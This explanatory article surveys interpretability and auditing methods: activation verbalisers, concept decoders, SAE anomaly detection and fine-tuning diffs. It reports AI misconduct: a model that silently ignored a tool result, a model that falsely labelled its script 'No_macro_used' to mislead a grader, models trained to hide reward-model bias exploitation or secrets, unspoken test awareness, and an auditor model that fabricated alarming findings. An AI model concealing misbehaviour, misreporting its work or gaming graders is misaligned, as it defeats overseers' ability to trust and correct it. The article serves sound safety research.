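An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two share most of their knowledge. This makes it harder to tell when a fact in an explanation comes from the verbaliser rather than the activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested NLAs on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and NLAs built for the original models named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned ones. The verbaliser couldn't have known which word to give, so that information came from the activations. The secrets were ordinary words, though, and a verbaliser may do worse with concepts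 it has no word for.

Another weakness of activation oracles is that the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that rewording a question shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names. An NLA gets no question, so an unexpected theme in its text is better evidence than a "yes" from an oracle. Oracles also did better when they started from NLA training than from no such training, but first training them to reproduce the preceding text often worked about as well and took less compute.

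Gong and colleagues note that familiar word associations can override what an activation contains, so the scores in Concept Lens don't depend on how likely the language model was to write a phrase.

### Making chosen facts readable

Dingeto's remedy is to change the model being explained instead of the verbaliser. The method, called RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers during the model's training. Each tries to predict a chosen fact from the model's activation:

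loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how strongly training pushes the model to keep those facts easy to read. In the artificial stories, newly trained verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the false codes disappeared.

In tests on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, Dingeto chose 64 words and trained new classifiers to tell whether each was present. The classifiers scored 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 for a control model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The decline in language-modelling performance was small enough to be noise. But only 44–46% of a new verbaliser's statements about the chosen content were true, so the free text remained unreliable.

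The classifiers are more useful than the text here because they can check it. They separated true claims from false ones with a score of 0.96. When an adversary edited descriptions to be false but still reconstruct well, the classifiers scored 0.95, while the control model's classifiers fell to 0.51. An auditor could use them to catch false claims about the 64 chosen words, a small fixed vocabulary, but the method gives no such protection for claims about anything else.

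### Free-text answers from a fixed dictionary

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) convert activations into a fixed vocabulary of concepts before generating text. Their encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 strongest for each token. The decoder, a language model, receives only those concepts and a question about the model under study, such as whether that model is using a shortcut. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to fit the answer.

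The researchers train the encoder and decoder together on web text. Llama 3.1 8B reads 32 tokens, the encoder summarises its activations on the last 16, and the decoder must predict the 16 tokens that follow. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions. A separate automatic method describes each concept using the passages where that concept is most active.

An auditor can trace an answer to a short list of concepts, each of which refers to the same vectors in every case. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, its refusals usually cited the user's safety. The decoder's explanations mentioned legal liability about half the time, and a concept related to legal matters was active in 48 of the 50 cases. That concept gives the decoder's explanations only weak support, because its description also covers full stops, formal contexts and references to future events, so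 it might be active on harmless requests too. Llama's reasons for refusing remain unknown.

The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked what else the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were active in more than 90% of cases. In earlier research, suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error. Agreement between the concepts and the text can't support the explanation by itself, but this intervention does.

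The bottleneck sometimes removes information that matters. Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could recognise that a disguised prompt would make Llama give dangerous instructions. It succeeded 50% of the time on one type of disguise, where every other method stayed below 30%. On another type, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate. The concepts also stopped becoming easier to interpret after about 100 million training tokens, and those of an ordinary SAE with 50 active concepts became easier to interpret than they were.

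Even a short list of concepts can be hard to use as an explanation. In one example, the decoder was asked whether Llama assumed that the user was male, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The user had asked about hormonal imbalances and mentioned neither name. The auditor can see which concepts the decoder received, but the decoder is a language model and can confabulate when it turns them into an answer.

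## Comparing cases and detecting anomalies

An auditor with 100,000 explanations can read only a few, so a program has to pick out the unusual ones. An anomaly detector gives each case a score and flags the case if the score is above a threshold. It needs a common scale, so that a given number means the same thing in every case, and a record of normal cases to compare new ones with. Fixed atoms provide the scale, as long as they keep their meaning across inputs. When the vocabulary changes with the input, the auditor has to construct a scale first.

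### Scoring a fixed code

Suppose a lender has stored the codes of 10,000 ordinary applications. The atom for "retired" is active in 2,000 of them, the atom for "first job" in 1,000, and the atom for "income from gambling" in 10. A new application can be unusual in several ways.

- *A rare atom.* If an atom is active in a fraction p of the record, it can score −log₁₀ p. "Retired" has a fraction of 0.2 and scores 0.7, while "income from gambling" has a fraction of 0.001 and scores 3. The application gets the score of its rarest active atom.
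- *A rare combination.* If "retired" and "first job" were unrelated, they would occur together in about 0.2 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 200 applications. If only 2 applications have both, the pair is 100 times rarer than expected and scores log₁₀(200/2) = 2. Checking the atoms one at a time would miss this, because both are common.
- *A large residual.* Suppose activations have three numbers and the dictionary has two atoms, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The activations (3, 4, 0.2) and (3, 4, 1) both get the code (3, 4), but their residuals have lengths of 0.2 and 1. If residuals in the record average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second activation is 8 standard deviations above normal.

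To set a threshold, the lender scores ordinary applications that are not in the record and picks a level that, say, 5% of them exceed. Guessing a threshold from the rarity of single atoms doesn't work. If a dictionary has 10,000 atoms and each is active in one application in 10,000, applications contain an average of one such rare atom each.

An application can also have common atoms with unusual weights. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test for this in image classifiers by comparing a picture's code a(x) with μ, the average code of the class that the network predicted:

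s(x) = a(x)·μ / (‖a(x)‖ ‖μ‖)

If μ is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a picture with the code (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96 and one with the code (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36. A low score suggests an anomaly. The method averages the scores from several layers of the network.

### Benchmarks on photographs

Early versions of this idea came from prototype networks. PIP-Net, from 2023, can leave a picture unclassified if it matches none of the network's prototypes. A method called prototypical concept-based explanations records typical patterns of concept use for each class and flags predictions that depart from them. The recent benchmarks described here use SAE atoms instead.

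In the usual test, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet receives pictures that belong to none of them. *Near* anomalies resemble ImageNet classes, and *far* ones look quite different. The AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal picture, so random guessing gives 50%. The *miss rate* is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of normal pictures. Papers usually call this the false positive rate because they count "normal" as the positive answer.

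Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) found in *Sparsity as a Key* that an anomalous picture activates many of the atoms typical of the class the network assigns it to. Wildlife photographs that a network misclassified as plant pots activated the plant-pot atoms and hardly any atoms of an unrelated class. A list of active atoms could therefore look like a sensible explanation of a wrong answer. The anomalies differed from normal pictures in spreading their weight more evenly across atoms, whereas normal pictures concentrated it on a few.

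Their score measures this difference:

score = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is atom i's share of the picture's weight on the class's typical atoms, and Qᵢ is its usual share for that class. If the usual shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a picture with the same shares scores 0, and one with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 scores about 0.23.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, concentrate on near anomalies. They found that two pictures of the same class typically share only about 5 of their 32 active atoms. They argue that this leaves no consistent coordinates for a class, which is too strong, because inactive atoms have a weight of zero and whole codes remain comparable. But it is hard to estimate how a class normally varies across thousands of mostly inactive atoms. Shin and Kim therefore choose the 16 most active atoms for each class and measure how far a picture lies from the class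 average within the subspace those atoms span. They give more importance to directions in which the class varies little, then add half of this standardised score to that of an existing detector.

The table compares the three methods with RMDS, a detector that uses raw activations. RMDS measures how far an activation lies from the average for a class, relative to its distance from the average for all training images. All figures are for ViT-B/16 networks and are averaged over the five datasets that the three studies share.

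| Study | AUROC with SAE atoms | AUROC with RMDS | Missed with SAE atoms | Missed with RMDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karmacharya and colleagues | 88.9% | 87.5% | 38.8% | 43.8% |
| Oh and colleagues | 87.3% | 87.6% | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Shin and Kim (added to RMDS) | 88.0% | 87.6% | 42.0% | 43.6% |

SAE atoms reduced the miss rate by about 2 to 5 percentage points, which is useful but leaves around 40% of anomalies undetected. With 100 anomalies among 100,000 cases, such a detector would catch about 60 and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 84 would be real. On the hardest dataset of near anomalies, even Karmacharya and colleagues' method missed 83.8% of them.

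Karmacharya and colleagues report better averages over eight datasets, with an AUROC of 92.4% and a miss rate of 26.4%. The lowest miss rate among the raw-activation detectors was 33.9%. However, the three extra datasets contain handwritten digits, items of clothing and medical images, which are easier to distinguish from ordinary photographs. Part of the advantage also comes from using several layers, since the AUROC of another detector, KNN, also rose when the researchers gave it the same extra layers without an SAE.

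The results also depend on the network. On the older ResNet-50, Karmacharya and colleagues' method missed 30.5% of anomalies and ViM missed 29.3%. ViM combines the classifier's output with the residual of the raw activation, which is the part that lies outside the main directions of normal data. None of these studies used the residual of a learned dictionary as an anomaly score, which would be a natural next step.

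On a third network, Swin-T, Oh and colleagues list an average miss rate of 44.0% for their method and 41.4% for RMDS, but the averages calculated from their separate figures for near and far anomalies are about 44% for both methods.

Shin and Kim ran the widest comparison. Adding their score to each of 18 detectors improved the AUROC on near anomalies on all seven networks. On ViT-B/16, it raised the AUROC of one strong detector from 79.9% to 81.2%. Using 16 random SAE atoms instead gave 79.3%, so the choice of atoms mattered. But 16 principal components for each class, which don't require an SAE, gave 81.6%. Principal components also did slightly better than SAE atoms on Swin-T but clearly worse on ResNet-50. A fixed subspace for each class helps, and an SAE is one of several ways to get it.

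The main advantage of SAE atoms may be that they help explain what was unusual about a picture after a detector flags it. Karmacharya and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 name the atoms and judge whether the strongest ones fitted each picture. The names fitted normal pictures more often than anomalous ones, especially in later layers. But detection improved as more atoms became active, levelling off at around 448, and some of the dictionaries for ViT-B/16 used 384 per picture. An explanation listing that many atoms would be too long to be practical, so a reader would see only a small part of what the detector used.

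### Unseen atoms in a language model

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the simplest form of the rare-atom score, the number of active SAE atoms that had never appeared in the detector's record. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others, such as Bob. The record consisted of easy questions with a few of the Alice-type names, and the test used harder questions with new names of both types.

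On Llama 3.1 8B, this score had an average AUROC of 0.737. A detector that measured each raw activation's distance from the average normal activation scored 0.741, and one that compared each raw activation with its nearest neighbours scored 0.762. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the atom count and the distance detector had a correlation of 0.99. The dictionary therefore seems to have captured much the same differences as the raw activations.

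The averages also combine very different results across tasks. Counting new atoms detected the faulty rule almost perfectly in addition and multiplication. On questions about city populations, all detectors together averaged 0.494 on Llama, no better than chance, although the model had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all the models and tasks. They used SAEs from the original model, so the dictionary may have lacked atoms for anything new that the fine-tuned models had learned.

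### Regaining a common scale

Explanations that use concept embeddings, attention to an input's own words, or free text have no fixed atoms to count. Identical codes can also describe different activations, as the example of two applicants with the code (5, 0) showed. There are three main ways to put such explanations on a common scale.

An auditor can compare explanations that use different vocabularies by mapping them back to activation space. If the dictionary changes with the input, the auditor multiplies each code a(x) by its own dictionary D(x). If the explanation is text from an NLA, the reconstructor turns it into a vector. The auditor can then measure distances between cases as usual.

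Mapping an explanation back to a vector loses the concept names and everything the explanation left out, such as the 20–40% of variance that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs don't explain. An anomaly might be in what was left out. The vector is also a poor check on details, since Denamganaï found that changing one claim in a description barely changed the vector. An auditor who has the original activations could run a detector on them instead. Mapping back is more useful when the auditor has kept only the explanations, or wants to see how much an edit to the text matters.

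**Compare the subspaces that the atoms span.** If each case has m atoms, the auditor first replaces them with m perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace, and makes these the columns of a matrix Q. The overlap between two cases is then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / m

where the squared length adds up the squares of all the entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

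For example, one applicant's atoms might be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another's (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). No atom appears in both explanations, but the two pairs span the same plane, so the overlap is 1. If a third applicant's atoms are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the overlap with the first is 0.5.

This comparison ignores where an activation lies within its subspace, so two very different activations can have an overlap of 1. It is also useless when the atoms span the whole space, as the two axes do in the earlier two-dimensional example, because the overlap is then always 1. Shin and Kim's method avoids both problems by fixing one small subspace per class and measuring positions inside it, but that makes the vocabulary fixed again. Free text has no atoms, so this comparison doesn't apply to it directly.

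**One method is to sort the explanations into fixed categories.** A person or a language model reads each explanation and answers the same questions about it, such as whether it mentions debt. The answers form a code of ones and zeros, to which the same scores for rare atoms and rare combinations apply. Sorting is the most practical option for text, and it keeps the names readable. But it discards anything without a category, and the person or model doing the sorting makes mistakes, as Arcuschin and colleagues' language model did.

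### Measuring unspoken test awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a single category to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested without saying so. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens in Claude's responses, excluding tool calls, and generated an NLA description for each. A language model graded whether each description showed awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did.

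The grader counted references to a test, such as "this is a safety evaluation context", but not descriptions of a task's format, such as a note that a question was in the format of an Indian chemistry exam. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

Each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged, so that agreement rate is not enough by itself. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary descriptions and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of ordinary transcripts. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were about designing evaluations. Its error rate on ordinary coding work must therefore be far below 3% per description.

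The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise level, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%. The measured rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers made changes that should raise or lower the rate:

- They compared evaluations with ordinary use, which should have a lower rate.
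- They added a vector for test awareness to the model's activations, or subtracted it. In all six evaluations where they tried both, the rate rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One rewrite turned an exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

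These results support using the NLA measure to compare conditions, but they give less reason to trust a low rate of detected suspicion. In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the measure detected suspicion. The 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark didn't mention a test.

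The sorting also limits what the measure can detect. If the same 50 descriptions repeatedly mentioned some other concern, the grader would not record it, because its only category is test awareness.

### Putting the dictionary on the input

Schnake and colleagues' method, DictXAI, published in October 2026, uses a predefined dictionary that describes the input instead of the activations. It has three steps:

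1. It finds weights a that minimise ½‖x − Da‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). As in the SAE loss, this balances accuracy against the number of atoms.
2. It adds the remainder, x − Da, as one extra atom for that input.
3. It divides the model's output among the atoms. The simplest rule is to remove one atom and see how much the output changes: Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − aⱼdⱼ).

The code doesn't depend on the model, so two networks with different architectures can share one vocabulary. Suppose removing an atom for a stripe lowers the first network's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and the second's from 0.9 to 0.85. The stripe contributed 0.6 to the first score and 0.05 to the second, so the first network relied on it much more. Atoms from inside the two networks couldn't be compared this way, because each network has its own activation space. Schnake and colleagues present comparison across architectures as a main advantage,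 but none of their experiments tests it.

The extra atom is different for every input, so an auditor can't compare its contribution in this way. The auditor can still record how large the contribution is. A large contribution means the dictionary lacks something the model used.

The main experiment tested whether DictXAI could isolate a misleading cue. Schnake and colleagues added a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature to every training image of a handwritten 6, so a network could recognise the digit by the mark. They trained a dictionary of 400 atoms on the marked images. They then removed the atoms that contributed most in the area of the mark, retrained the network and tested it on images where the mark no longer indicated a 6.

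The best results came after removing 2.8% of the atoms for the stripe, 5.8% for the dotted line and 1.0% for the signature. Accuracy was then within 0.7 percentage points of a network retrained on unmarked images. Removing single pixels worked less well and required removing a larger share. However, the researchers gave the program each mark's location, so the experiment tests how cleanly the dictionary separates a known cue from the rest of the image, not whether anyone would notice the cue.

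DictXAI needs inputs of a fixed size, so it doesn't yet work on raw text. Its dictionary can also grow very quickly as inputs get larger.

### Noticing a problem that nobody has named

People can use a grader for test awareness or a map of where stripes appear to find only the problems that someone has specified. It is harder to detect problems that nobody has thought of.

In their best example, Schnake and colleagues trained a network on heart recordings to classify the main electrical spike of a heartbeat as narrow or wide, with 95% accuracy. They explained its decisions with a dictionary of 300,000 standard waveforms and averaged each waveform's contribution over 200 recordings from each class. These averages are meaningful only because every explanation uses the same dictionary. They suggested that the network mainly detected wide spikes and classified a spike as narrow when it detected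 no wide one.

This implied that the network might report a normal heartbeat if noise hid a wide spike, a weakness that the accuracy figure didn't show. The researchers then added noise to the recordings. Moderate amounts did shift the answers towards "narrow", but extreme amounts reversed the shift. The fixed vocabulary helped people find the problem before it caused any visible errors, though they still had to interpret the averages themselves because no detector raised an alarm.

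Automatic detectors do worse when they have no examples of the problem. Johnston and colleagues distinguish an *online* setting, where the detector has only normal cases and must catch a problem the first time it occurs, from an *offline* setting, where it can also use the unlabelled test cases. The best average AUROC was 0.762 online and 0.791 offline on Llama, and 0.852 online and 0.936 offline on Mistral 7B. The unseen-atom score belongs to the online setting, which is more relevant for high-stakes uses.

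The photograph benchmarks also keep anomalies out of the detector's record. But many studies reuse the same few datasets, so researchers can adapt their methods to them over time. An alarm on one of these datasets also means only that a picture is unfamiliar. A model can make a harmful decision about an ordinary case, as in the loan applications that differed only in religion, and a detector of unusual inputs has no basis for flagging it.

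Direct evidence on input-dependent vocabularies is missing. None of these benchmarks compares concept embeddings, query-dependent attention or NLA text with a raw-activation detector on the same anomalies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that simple classifiers on the activations might also detect unspoken test awareness, but their measurement doesn't include that comparison.

Johnston and colleagues' models would suit such a test, because the prompts that trigger the faulty rule are known. Researchers could generate NLA descriptions for the normal questions, convert them to scores by mapping them back or by sorting them, and compare the miss rates with those of the existing detectors. Confabulation could be a serious obstacle, because invented names would make ordinary cases look different from one another. The detector would then need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms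 and would miss more real anomalies.

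## What audits of real systems have shown

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), some details in the text are invented, so the company's researchers use other methods to try to confirm what it suggests. They confirmed some explanations better than others.

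### Replies in the wrong language

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated NLA text for several of these conversations. In one, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The idea that the user's first language was Russian recurred in the NLA text, even at tokens before the word "vodka".

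The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They also counted how often the NLA text named each language in five conversations that switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The text named the language of the coming reply well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. Random mentions of foreign languages would not have produced this pattern.

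The persistence of these references suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint cues. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

The explanation would have been in doubt if Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found no faulty multilingual training data, and it would have failed if the NLA text had pointed to Korean before a reply in Russian. A stronger test would be to correct the data, retrain the model and see whether it stopped switching languages, but they don't report one. The faulty data are still a likely cause, because the fault is so specific. It is less clear how much the NLA contributed to the diagnosis, since someone might have suspected bad multilingual data from the replies alone.

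### A tool result that the model ignored

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to run code to solve an arithmetic problem with the answer 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. It also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer.

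Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE atom contributed to an output. Atoms for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. An atom for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the answer, but the earlier 91 did so more strongly. If the atoms for 91 had appeared only after the tool call, or if the tool's result had influenced the answer more, the graph would have contradicted the NLA text.

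The graph supports the claim about arithmetic, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant to deceive. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to hide it, because the references to deception didn't appear earlier. This argument is weak because NLA text can miss something the model writes down, as the blackmail evaluation showed, so it could also miss a plan to deceive. The graph also only estimates effects, so a more direct test would be to suppress the atoms for 91 and see whether the answer changed to 492.

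### A false label in a script

The evidence is weaker in a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. A training task prohibited macros, but the model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA text described the model as thinking about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

Anyone reading the script can see that the label was false, but the only evidence for the motive is the NLA text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied awareness of a grader further in the experiment where Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number although its instructions rewarded even ones. Raising the stated reward made even answers more common, so the reward seemed to matter. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, and it didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's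 public interface. Even a robust result would not have shown why a different model wrote the false label.

In the first two cases, auditors drew a possible explanation from the free text and tested it with other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that NLAs are most useful for finding such explanations, since auditors often begin without a precise question. For example, an auditor would not have thought to ask a question-answering tool whether the model believed the user was Russian.

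In another case, the researchers already suspected that Opus 4.6 had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers when they used NLAs to investigate why it kept answering 48 although its own written calculations gave 24. Someone who reads loose, partly invented text with a suspicion already in mind can easily find support for it, so independent checks are more important.

### A benchmark with a known answer

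Real audits have no known answers to check findings against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to be misaligned. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases, from a preference for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal this.

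An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. The researchers varied whether the agent had an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for the training data. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
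|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable improvement |
| First training stage only, with the invented documents | No benefit, as search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All stages | More wins | No reliable improvement |

The figures in the first row come from Anthropic's announcement. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and ran the NLA on the response. Some of the NLA's output described the habit as an example of known reward-model biases.

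Agents with only the first stage of the data did better than agents with all of it. The first group tended to search for "reward model" and find the invented documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected misalignment to come from there. A plain text search can therefore be more useful than either kind of explanation when an auditor has the right data.

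A success rate of 12–15% is a clear improvement but still low. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded. An auditor without the answer key would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

Three features of the test make it hard to generalise from:

- *The verbaliser's knowledge.* Neither the NLA nor the SAE trained on the invented documents. But the NLA's verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them. This is a legitimate advantage, because an auditor of a real model could do the same. It does make the text ambiguous, though. The text can reveal that the model knows about the biases without showing that this knowledge produced a particular recipe.
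- *The choice of layer.* The researchers read activations just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a representation of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
- *The grading.* The researchers extended an existing rubric because it gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. They adjusted it until Claude Opus 4.6, which did the grading, agreed with their own judgements of 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, but it does favour tools that read activations.

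The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit to its cause, which fits the earlier finding that NLA text is more reliable about themes than about details.

Fixed vocabularies can also provide clues to a planted motive. The *J-lens* translates activations into words from the model's own list of tokens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the lens produced "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. A few words are a weaker clue than a sentence about known biases, and they are easier to interpret for someone who already knows the planted motive.

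### Finding what fine-tuning added

In work from Anthropic's fellowship programme published on November 23, 2026, Shone and Dunlap audited open-weight models using the models' own neurons. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings, so the method needed no labelled examples or trained dictionary.

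The researchers first compared neurons with other tools on two ordinary tasks, detecting harmful text and steering a model. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the model about as well as vectors from trained methods. An auditor with good labels should therefore probably still train a classifier for detection, though neurons are more attractive when nobody knows what to label.

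For the audits, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This works because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so neuron 500 in layer 10 has an obvious counterpart. Two separately trained dictionaries have no such correspondence. The test models had three kinds of planted behaviour:

- *backdoors*, which make a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears
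- *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely
- *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it

Changes in the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The researchers could check the findings because they knew what each model's training was meant to add. The method would have failed if the changed neurons had been unrelated to the planted behaviour.

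Another case concerned models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. A low test score could mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer uses it. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, and that methods whose effects generalise seem to work through something like a backdoor. A claim that knowledge is hidden is easier to test than a claim about a motive, because if certain neurons are hiding the knowledge, reversing the changes to those neurons should restore correct answers.

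These audits required the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model. Outsiders can get them for many open models, but for Claude they would have to rely on Anthropic.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards this kind of investigation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Alongside basic science, its two main applications are monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

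One reason for the change of priorities is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The change isn't evidence that the tools work, but it makes the quality of these audits more important. An incomplete vocabulary may be enough to find the cause of one strange behaviour, but monitoring also requires knowing how often the tool misses problems or raises false alarms.

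### Leads that went nowhere

The Claude cases are successes that the developer selected and reported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count how often NLA text led someone to look for a cause that didn't exist. For example, auditors who confirmed 4 leads would have been right 80% of the time if they had followed 5 and 8% of the time if they had followed 50, but the published cases could look the same.

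The benchmark doesn't fill this gap, because the model always had a hidden motive for the agents to find. A win rate also doesn't show how many losing agents confidently reported a false motive and how many found nothing.

Automated auditors can make false reports. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models. They first tried rewarding it for how concerning its findings were, and then for finding behaviours they had planted. Under these rewards, it learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

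Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, but they also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. When these models made up half of the training, the auditor scored 99.6 on their measure of avoiding false positives. NLA audits need a similar control. Researchers could give the agent an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and an NLA, then count how often the agent reports a hidden motive.

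Outside reviewers can't easily supply the missing numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. With this access, they could judge the company's reasoning but couldn't look for failed leads that the report didn't mention. They expect different terms for future reviews.

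### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders in the United States to explain refusals accurately. Regulation B sets out the details and includes the sample form with 23 reasons.

The CFPB's 2023 circular rejected ticking the closest reason on the form, but it is only guidance, so the bureau can withdraw it without changing the regulation. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. Whatever the circular's status, lenders in 2026 must still give the actual reason, because the instructions for the sample form contain the same rule. The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored.

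The commentary adds that a lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, just because the applicant might not see its relevance. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. For systems that give points for each factor, it describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

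Suppose two of the factors have these points:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 38 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 25 | 35 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 20 points short on income and 15 on employment, so income is the main reason. The gaps are 18 and 25 when the comparison is with all applicants, which makes employment the main reason. When there are many factors and only four reasons can be given, the choice of method can determine which reasons the applicant sees. Even a fixed list with exact arithmetic can therefore produce two different explanations of the same refusal, and both are acceptable under the commentary.

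An examiner who has the scoring system and the applicant's record can repeat the subtraction. A notice is wrong if it gives a factor that the system didn't score, or omits one with a larger gap than those it lists. The applicant usually can't check this because the notice doesn't include the points or the averages. The check is harder if the lender uses a neural network, which doesn't normally give each factor its own points. The lender then has to choose a method for dividing the decision among the factors, and the examiner has to test that method before relying on its reasons.
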